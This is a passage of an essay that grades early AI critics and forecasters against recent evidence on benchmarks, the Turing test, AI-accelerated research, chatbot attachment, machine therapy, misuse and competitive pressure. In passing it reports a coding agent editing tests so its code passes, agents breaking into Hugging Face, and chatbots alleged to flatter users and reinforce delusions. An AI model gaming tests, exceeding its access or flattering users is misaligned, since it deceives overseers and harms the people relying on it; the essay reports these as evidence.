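Dreyfus's doubts have held up best in pattern recognition. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. For one question, the model has to look at a photograph and count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so that the researchers could tell whether a model had mastered a task or got lucky.

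The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong at least once, so the collection over-represents known weaknesses. The 73 per cent figure therefore does not show that most mistakes in ordinary use are visual.

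Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples that sound even more like Dreyfus. Three leading models answered no on all three attempts when asked whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf, although the shelf had gaps. When asked whether the chains on a horse-drawn plough were bearing weight, they answered that the chains hung slack, but the chains were taut. These failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

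A person who has pulled on a chain knows what a taut one looks like, and Dreyfus would say the models fail because they have never had a body to learn this with. But captions rarely mention whether a chain is taut, so the models may have been trained on too few examples. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on many more labelled pictures of chains. If the errors disappeared, the model would not have needed a body.

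### Was Dreyfus vindicated or refuted?

Those who call Dreyfus vindicated can point to Cyc, which used the method he attacked. Douglas Lenat began the project in the 1980s to write down common sense by hand. According to Zhang, Lenat expected to need 10 million pieces of information. Cyc eventually held more than twice that many but never mastered ordinary language, whereas systems that learned from data did.

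The passage that best supports this verdict is Dreyfus's claim that the only way to make a computer understand and translate a natural language was "to program it to learn about the world". He also quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wanted a machine that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a good description of a neural network.

But two pages after the remark about learning, Dreyfus wrote that computers could not avoid the problem by learning, because learning a language already requires the human abilities they lack. He called everyday, non-formal activity "totally intractable" for digital computers and wrote "None" in the column for the kind of program that might handle it. He also wrote that machines that could do such things "could not be digital computers". These passages strongly support the other verdict.

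Engineers often round each weight in a language model to one of only 16 values, and the model loses little of its ability. Language models evidently do not need a smooth range of voltages. This weakens the argument, which a defender of Dreyfus might make, that a neural network is not really digital in his sense because its weights imitate continuous quantities.

Dreyfus may have been right that knowledge of chairs, hunger and toy boxes originally comes from having a body, but he was wrong to see no other way for a machine to get it. Language models have no bodies, yet they learn about these things from centuries of writing by people who do.

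Dreyfus was also less perceptive about pattern recognition than some of the researchers he criticised. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser had written that the most important kind of learning was still missing, because no program could generate its own features for telling patterns apart. Dreyfus thought even this was too optimistic because he doubted that recognition depended on lists of features at all. Neural networks later succeeded largely by learning their own features, but they do not store them as a readable list, so Dreyfus was not entirely wrong.

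### A limit for language models?

Some philosophers' arguments about rule-following programs have been adapted to neural networks. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) draws on Dreyfus and on Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who influenced him. It argues that language models will always "hallucinate", or produce fluent statements with no basis in fact, because words in a language model get their meaning only from other words. It says people also understand things through time, mood and what they care about, and that this understanding rules out some statements before anyone thinks of making them.

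Their example is a request to explain how Aristotle's philosophy benefited from what he learned from Galileo, who lived about nineteen centuries after him. A model may be able to state both men's dates and still write a plausible essay about Galileo's influence on Aristotle, because nothing in the request prompts it to use them.

Ackermann and Emanuilov admit that the newest models are less likely to make this mistake, but say that such improvements only mask the problem. If every success only masks the problem, no success could count as evidence against their claim, so it fails the first of the four tests. They also make a more testable claim, that a model cannot hold back because it must always produce another word. But those words can be "I don't know" or a request for a person's help.

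### Turing's forecast

Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average interrogator at least three times in ten after five minutes of questions. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published the best test of this prediction, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator spent five minutes exchanging typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, then had to say which was the person. Students and people recruited online played about a thousand of these games.

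| Program | How often interrogators chose it as the person |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

The character was a shy young person who knew internet slang. When playing this character, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people did. Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s did slightly better than GPT-4o, which suggests that ability alone does not make a program seem human in a five-minute conversation.

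Playing a prepared character may have been against Turing's rules. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing excluded machines built specifically to pass. In 1951 Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce a form its makers had already intended would be "a gross form of cheating". On this reading, Eugene Goostman, a scripted program that posed as a 13-year-old boy and fooled a third of its judges in 2014, does not count. The models in the 2025 test had learned language from data, and two of them passed as human more than three times in ten even without a character. That was still well below the 50 per cent expected if nobody could tell the difference.

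Turing's date was therefore wrong by more than twenty years. By 2000, ordinary computers did have about as much storage as he had forecast, but Llama 3.1, which passed the test, uses far more. Its 405 billion weights, at 16 binary digits each, take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, some 6,500 times his figure. A smaller model might also have passed. Llama's storage is within the range of estimates for the brain that he reported, though far above the low end he preferred.

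More importantly, Turing was right that a machine could master language, and that it should do so by learning. He was replying to critics such as Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who, according to Gonçalves, had insisted on language because they thought no machine could ever master it.

His other forecast, that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them, has not come true. Part of the reason may be what researchers call the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it.

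### Good's explosion

I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by the end of the twentieth century. No machine yet meets his definition, since leading models still make mistakes about everyday things such as steaming mugs. But machines began to speed up the design of other machines before reaching that level, a possibility his argument did not consider.

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small METR team studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's evidence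 supports.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

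METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that growth in the computing power used to train the models was not the explanation. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave too little weight to the computing power researchers use for experiments, and that counting it would bring AI's share below half.

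Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the work that researchers get done but they have no more computing power for experiments, progress speeds up by only 46 per cent, because 2^0.55 is about 1.46. To double progress through labour alone, they would have to get about 3.5 times as much done. One condition missing from Good's argument is that researchers must be able to test their ideas before those ideas are of much use.

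Other signs of a speed-up are harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this that coding agents had more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

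Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two of the company's statements. On 9 November the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. In a filing to investors the next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is a forecast.

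METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed their early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low catastrophic risk. METR published the review in November, after Anthropic had moved on to newer models. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions.

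An intelligence explosion would need a series of doublings. METR has observed one, which could be followed by either an explosion or a levelling off. If the next gain is 50 per cent and each later one is half the one before, the pace will level off at a little under five times what it was before the observed doubling, which would be dramatic but not an explosion. If instead the next doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the pace would grow without limit within two years.

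Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving themselves, less than a year away. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but one uncertain change of pace, measured mostly on tasks with clear answers, is very little evidence for the extrapolation.

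### Values that nobody can write down

If Dreyfus had been right about the limits of digital computers, there would be little alignment problem, because machines that cannot do anything important do not need to be aligned. Still, his reasons for doubting them may have anticipated the problem, since people now often say that human values are hard to write as rules.

Dreyfus argued that people's needs are not always precise. People may feel only that a situation is unsatisfactory, and discover what they wanted when something relieves the feeling. A programmer therefore cannot specify their goals in advance as fixed data. For example, a couple who ask an architect for a comfortable house may not know that they want a quiet kitchen until they see the plans.

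This adds to Wiener's warning that people describe their purposes badly, since he usually wrote as if there were a definite purpose to describe. It also helps explain why developers train models on people's ratings instead of writing out what makes an answer good.

However, Dreyfus drew the wrong conclusion from it. He expected a machine with badly defined goals to get stuck, and did not foresee that it might work very well and achieve something nobody wanted. Vague goals also don't explain the clearest present cases, such as when a coding agent edits the tests to make its code pass, because the programmer knew what he wanted.

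The idea also predates 1965. Turing accepted in 1950 that nobody could write a complete set of rules of conduct, but he did not ask what this would mean for people trying to tell a machine what to do.

### Grades

Dreyfus was right in his narrow claim about the limits of hand-written rules. Simon and Papert both expected such rules to succeed, but sixty years of attempts, including Cyc, have not borne them out. Dreyfus was wrong in his broad claim about the limits of digital computers. Papert was right to reject that claim, but he was wrong to dismiss self-organising machines in favour of hand-written rules.

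| Claim or problem | Critic or respondent | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules will not master language and everyday situations | Dreyfus | Hit | Systems that learn succeeded where written rules had failed |
| No digital computer will master them | Dreyfus | Miss | Language models run on digital computers |
| Computers will manage only a little of chess, Go and difficult theorems | Dreyfus | Miss | They surpassed the best players and proved famous open problems |
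| Digital computers can become intelligent | Papert | Partial | Right about the ability, wrong about how it would come |
| Machine translation will fail because language is not formal | Taube | Miss | Neural networks translate without formal rules of language |
| A machine that learns can pass for a person in conversation | Turing | Hit | Named the right method, against critics who thought language out of reach |
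| It will do so by about 2000 | Turing | False alarm | More than twenty years too early |
| An ultraintelligent machine will probably exist before 2001 | Good | False alarm | None exists yet |
| Such a machine will set off an intelligence explosion | Good | Ungraded | The condition has not arisen |
| AI speeding up AI research | Good | Partial | Right that machines would help to design machines, but the effect so far is modest and began well below ultraintelligence |
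| AI speeding up AI research | Turing and Samuel | Partial | Expected machines to help write programs or design better machines, but did not foresee that progress might outrun the people checking it |
| AI speeding up AI research | Butler, Wiener, Dreyfus and Weizenbaum | Miss | Did not raise it |
| Misspecified objectives | Dreyfus | Miss | Saw that goals are hard to state, but expected the machine to fail instead of pursuing the wrong goal |

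## What happens to people who confide in machines?

Weizenbaum's worry about ELIZA's users did not depend on how capable computers would become. It contains at least five claims:

1. People will credit a program with understanding that it does not have.
2. A short exposure is enough for this to happen.
3. Some quite normal people will become deluded.
4. A machine therapist cannot cure anyone in a sufficiently full sense of the word.
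5. Confiding in machines will change how people see themselves.

### Something alive

Gonçalves argues that Turing noticed the ELIZA effect long before ELIZA existed. In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Turing wrote that anyone playing chess against a machine definitely feels he is up against "something alive". He added that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, so one man may think a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

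Turing had much the same idea before Weizenbaum remarked that a program's magic crumbles once someone explains it. But Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA, and she still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Her request suggested that people may want to confide in a program even when they know how it was made. Turing could hardly have learned this from chess machines, because people don't confide in them.

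### Feeling understood

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a chatbot's manner affects its users. The researchers altered Llama-3.1-70B with a "steering vector", a list of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding the vector made the model warm and personal, with jokes and claims about its own experiences. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

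The researchers prepared five versions and randomly assigned one to each of 2,028 British adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

On 100-point scales, users of the warm versions felt about 10 points better understood than users of the cold ones, and rated the AI 14 points closer to a friend. They also relied on it slightly more, for instance by acting on its advice, but did not find it more helpful. Weizenbaum had feared something like this in 1966. The Guardian's *‘A certain danger lurks there’* (2023) quotes his concern that people would credit computers with powers of judgment "deserving of credibility".

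On average, the people in this trial still regarded the AI as more of a tool than a friend, and most did not believe that AI is conscious. Weizenbaum's claim that ELIZA's users "unequivocally" treated it as a person is therefore too strong to describe them. Anyone who thought ELIZA understood them was wrong, but it is harder to say whether someone who thinks this of a language model is mistaken, because the model can summarise their problem and point out something they have overlooked.

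In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. But after a single conversation, the difference in belief that AI systems really are conscious was less than 1 point, which could easily be chance. After a month, the warm versions had raised that belief by about 5 points.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent of those in the month-long trial did. Their odds were twice those of people who had talked to it only once, which implies that roughly 28 per cent of them said goodbye. Some people were probably just being polite, but those who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness when conversations ended.

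### Dependence and loneliness

Over the month, the warm versions' 11-point advantage in engagement shrank to 4 points, while users' sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that giving 1,000 people a warm version instead of a cold one would produce about 43 more such users, or about 91 more if the conversations were also about emotional matters instead of politics. Four weeks of survey answers cannot establish an addiction, but the warm versions produced no measurable benefit to mental health or social life.

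In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. However, participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer.

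*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged saw less of other people and had lower well-being. The follow-up survey measured engagement, social contact and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show which came first.

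Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, which also met more people in person. The effect is small, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Mood and general well-being did not change.

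Most of these people were not confiding in ChatGPT. About 84 per cent used it mainly for productivity, and only 3 per cent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. Weizenbaum worried about people who pour out their hearts to a machine, but he did not consider that people who stop asking colleagues for help may become lonelier without ever feeling attached to a program.

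### Flattery and the states' lawsuits

ELIZA could hardly flatter anyone because it mostly repeated the user's own words, whereas a language model can tell a user that he is right and supply reasons he had not thought of.

Training can encourage this. Developers often reward the answers that people prefer in a single short exchange, which is when warmth is most appealing. A developer who collected ratings only from the first conversation in Kirk and colleagues' trial would see the 11-point advantage but not that it later shrank. In Wiener's terms, the user's approval is a colourful imitation of what is good for the user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o fawning, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

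Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about halfway between the neutral version in their trial and the moderately warm one that produced the most attachment. (The warmest version put people off.)

Programs sold as companions may have a stronger effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that they provoke unusually strong attachment and make users want to take care of them. ELIZA was not a commercial product, and Weizenbaum did not warn that a company might have reason to prolong the conversation.

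On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under consumer protection laws. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

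OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company also told Levy that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average gives little information about the heaviest users. If one teenager in twenty spent two hours a day on it and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

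The states have yet to prove any of this. Private plaintiffs have made allegations even closer to Weizenbaum's words about "quite normal people". Fortune (2025) reported on seven lawsuits in which plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. We cannot tell from lawsuits how common such cases are, or whether these people would have fallen ill anyway. None of the research trials described above measured delusions.

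The alleged delusions also differ from those Weizenbaum described, since he thought ELIZA's users were deluded about the program itself. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, attorneys general allege that chatbots encouraged delusions their users already had, or assured users that they were not delusional. If they are right, the main cause is that chatbots agree too readily, and a user could be harmed without ever mistaking one for a person.

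### McCarthy's question, with data

McCarthy asked why anyone should object to a machine that cures people. Researchers have now tried machine therapy on real patients.

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) describes 210 people who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, 106 of whom used Therabot for four weeks. Users' symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 per cent from their own earlier scores, though some users would have improved without help. More importantly, users did better than a control group of people on a waiting list, as Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) notes. Users also said they could trust Therabot about as much as a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's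 *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis, gives a broader estimate by pooling ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with control groups, so the average user ended up less depressed than about 66 per cent of people in those groups. Eight studies of anxiety showed no significant effect.

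Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, compared a chatbot called Kai with human therapy. They randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for twelve weeks. These were their average anxiety scores, on a scale from 0 to 21:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
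| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

Kai's users finished about two points ahead of both other groups, but more than half of that gap came from the other groups getting worse. Group therapy did no better than no therapy for anxiety, so Kai's advantage over it does not show that a chatbot can match a good therapist. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) gives similar results for 995 students, probably from the same trial, and reports no serious harm.

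Weizenbaum's claim that machines cannot cure people, taken in its ordinary sense, looks wrong for depression, though the effect of chatbots is modest. The results also fall short of what McCarthy imagined. Most of the trials compare a chatbot with no treatment. In one that included human counsellors, *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, neither the program nor the counsellors clearly worked better than no treatment.

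The trials also provide limited evidence that confiding in an ordinary chatbot helps. When Kai's software flagged signs of acute distress, licensed clinicians reviewed the alert and could step in. That arrangement is closer to Buchanan's manager, who can override the program, than to Sagan's rows of booths. Evidence on ordinary chatbots is mixed. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) studied 147 adults for three weeks and found that, on one of two scales, plain ChatGPT reduced depression scores about as much as a purpose-built therapy app did. In Kirk and colleagues' much larger trial, people who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

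Kuta and colleagues' participants knew which group they were in and had been told to treat ChatGPT as a therapist, so their expectations may explain part of the improvement. If talking to any fluent program helps about equally, Weizenbaum's question about what psychiatrists think they are doing becomes more pressing, because their special techniques may matter less than they suppose.

Only the moral part of his objection and his fear for human culture remain. A reduction in symptoms does not refute either, but it makes McCarthy's question harder to dismiss.

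### How people see themselves

Weizenbaum wrote that tools "instruct man about his own identity", in a passage quoted by *The New Republic*. He thought computers were reinforcing people's "ever more mechanistic image" of themselves, according to *The Limits of Computation*. None of these trials reports asking patients whether their image of themselves had changed in this way.

Zhao and colleagues came nearest to finding that using AI makes people feel like machines. Two weeks after their experiment ended, people who had given up AI for longer felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. This difference hadn't appeared at the end of the experiment, and only 442 of the 625 participants answered the later survey. Even if the result holds up, feeling less capable is different from feeling like a machine. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study instead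 came to see the machine as more like a person.

### Grades

Weizenbaum was right about attachment and over-trust. He could have been wrong, since people might have lost interest in conversational programs once the novelty wore off. He correctly blamed people's readiness to supply the understanding that the programs lacked, and he proposed two remedies: making a system's limits "brilliantly clear" and refusing to build some systems. His secretary's case suggests that the first may not be enough. Kirk and colleagues found a more promising remedy, which is to make the system colder. Users of the colder versions liked them more as the weeks went by, so developers may be able to encourage less attachment and still have a popular product.

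| Claim or problem | Critic or respondent | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-trust and emotional attachment | Weizenbaum | Hit | Named the cause and proposed remedies, though attachment deepens over weeks and he did not foresee that training could encourage it |
| Over-trust and emotional attachment | Turing | Partial | Noticed in 1948 that a machine can seem alive, but did not predict that people would depend on one |
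| Over-trust and emotional attachment | Wiener | Partial | Expected people to defer to machines out of laziness and gadget worship, but not to grow fond of them |
| Over-trust and emotional attachment | Butler, Good and Dreyfus | Miss | Butler foresaw practical dependence; none of them raised misplaced trust or affection |
| Some normal people will become deluded | Weizenbaum | Ungraded | The evidence so far consists of allegations |
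| Machine therapy cannot cure | Weizenbaum | Miss | Chatbots have reduced depression in randomised trials; the claim gets no grade if "cure" requires a human therapist |
| Programs could treat psychiatric patients | Colby and Sagan | Partial | Right that programs could relieve symptoms, but few trials compare them with human therapists |
| Machine therapy makes patients see themselves as objects | Weizenbaum | Ungraded | These trials did not measure it |

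## Problems the critics missed and warnings that proved wrong

Seven of the nine present problems now have grades. The other two are misuse and competitive pressure. Wiener and Weizenbaum also made a few forecasts that proved wrong, and leaving those out of the score would make their record look better than it is.

### Misuse by states and by individuals

Wiener mostly feared machines in the hands of powerful people. In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed Wiener's book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*. Dubarle imagined a "machine à gouverner" (governing machine) that would collect data about a population and work out the state's best move, as a chess program does. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) replied that such a machine was much too crude to take control by itself. He thought the danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to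 control everyone else. He had already refused to help the military. Less than two years after the war, an aircraft company's scientist asked him for an account of his wartime research, and *A Scientist Rebels* is his answer.

In 1972, Weizenbaum asked whether anybody except governments and very large corporations could use gigantic computer systems, and whether they would not use them "mainly for antihuman purposes". He added that he was calling such systems possibly, not necessarily, evil, so this was a rather cautious warning.

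The two men feared some kinds of misuse that now occur. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) mentions a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign against Ukraine.

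But the users also include ordinary criminals and politically motivated individuals. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's main finding on cyberattacks is that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills. Even lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. Anthropic thinks the greatest risk is that attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, not that AI will find new flaws for them. The company picked its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

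The finding on biology is harder to interpret. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade the immune system. This could have helped somebody make a weapon, but people who apply for grants are usually scientists with an institution behind them, so the case is poor evidence that a lone individual can now build a biological weapon.

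Neither Wiener nor Weizenbaum considered the lone attacker. Weizenbaum's omission is understandable, because large computers were expensive and few people outside big organisations could use one. Wiener has less of an excuse, because in the same 1950 book he predicted that a computer good enough to control a factory would cost only a few thousand dollars, but he did not ask who else might buy one.

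Robert Fano, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closer in 1964. He was in charge of building a computer system that more than a hundred people could use at once. He told U.S. News & World Report that a computer, like a knife, could be a dangerous weapon in the hands of an "irresponsible individual". He meant the comparison to be reassuring, since people don't ban knives, but a person with a computer can hurt people who are much farther away.

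### Competitive pressure

The ninth problem is that developers cut back on safety for fear that rivals will get ahead. Wiener described something like it in the arms race with the Soviet Union. He thought that no country could keep a scientific secret for long, partly because knowing that a problem has an answer gets a scientist about halfway to finding it. The enemy would therefore soon have each new weapon too, which would create a need for the next one, in a "vast apocalyptic spiral" that he said had no end.

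He also noticed that developing a technology in haste makes its dangers arrive sooner. Because of the effort to build the atomic bomb, Americans needed protection from the radiation of their own new industry. Without the war, he thought, they probably would not have had to worry about this for another twenty years.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI might soon advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the people giving the warning helped lead the competing companies. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not promise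 to slow down themselves.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. The comparison doesn't fit perfectly, because OpenAI paused its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a company can evidently stop alone for a while after a serious enough incident.

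In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Two months later Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. China dismissed the appeal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Wiener, who had called the Soviet enemy "the reflection of ourselves in a mirage", would have recognised the suspicion.

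All this is better evidence that companies will not slow down than that they are cutting back on safety, since a company could keep up both its pace and its spending on safety. But safety work also takes time, and the signatories said they might need more time.

Wiener also faced the question of whether scientists should develop a technology that worries them. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) argued that suppressing the new techniques would only leave them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". A year later he considered giving his ideas on automatic factories to an honest and liberal company, but admitted that he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust with them and strong enough to keep control of the results.

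Amodei describes Anthropic's founding in similar terms. He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, so the company tried to show that a careful developer could also succeed commercially. He now thinks more is needed. Weizenbaum would have rejected either man's excuse, but he objected on moral grounds and did not predict what competing companies would do.

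Butler had described this competitive pressure in 1872. His fictional *The Book of the Machines* says that machines cannot struggle with one another, so they have got people to do it for them, and that anyone who fails to do his best to advance them is "left behind in the race of competition". Butler was writing about machines, whereas Wiener's spiral was mainly about bombs. Neither man predicted that the makers of intelligent machines would neglect safety to stay ahead, so each gets a partial grade. They still did better than Burck, who expected competition to keep companies careful. Competition gives a company a reason to avoid mistakes that damage its own business, but not necessarily those that harm others.

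### The factory without employees

Wiener's worst forecast concerned jobs. In an August 1949 letter to Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union, he predicted "the factory without employees" and disastrous unemployment (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener, 1949). He guessed that the situation would become critical in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war made it urgent to replace workers who had joined the armed forces. He suggested that the union either help produce the machines and keep the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea.

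His book repeats the forecast in stronger terms. He wrote that, compared with the coming unemployment, even the depression of the 1930s would "seem a pleasant joke". His argument was short:

1. An automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave.
2. Anyone who competes with slave labour must accept the conditions of slave labour.
3. Machines will soon compete with everybody whose job consists of simple, repeated judgments, in offices as well as factories.
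4. There will therefore be mass unemployment.

Time's *Come the Revolution*, from about 1950, reports an estimate that intelligent machines would replace some 7.5 million workers in ten years, roughly one American worker in eight.

The mass unemployment that Wiener expected within ten to twenty years, between 1959 and 1969, did not occur, as Bailey also concludes in *Were the Luddites right?* The American unemployment rate in that period peaked at an average of 6.7 per cent in 1961 and was down to 3.5 per cent by 1969, compared with about 25 per cent in 1933. Even so, more than a million factory workers lost their jobs to automation in the first wave, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, according to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*.

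The machines arrived roughly when predicted, and American manufacturers had thousands of computers by the early 1960s, but the prediction got the economics wrong. If a factory needs half as many workers for each car, but lower prices double its sales, it employs as many workers as before. Even if it employs fewer, its customers can spend what they save on other things, which somebody has to provide. Wiener listed jobs that he thought machines would not take over, such as those in the corner grocery and the corner garage, but did not consider that such jobs might multiply.

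In the 1954 edition, after two large meetings with business managers, Wiener wrote that he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic", though he left the forecast in place. By 1963 his pessimism had returned, and in the preface to *God and Golem, Inc* he described unemployment from automation as "no longer conjectural". The American unemployment rate that year was 5.7 per cent. Writing in 1964, Burck rightly dismissed the fear and expected the computer to keep the economy growing.

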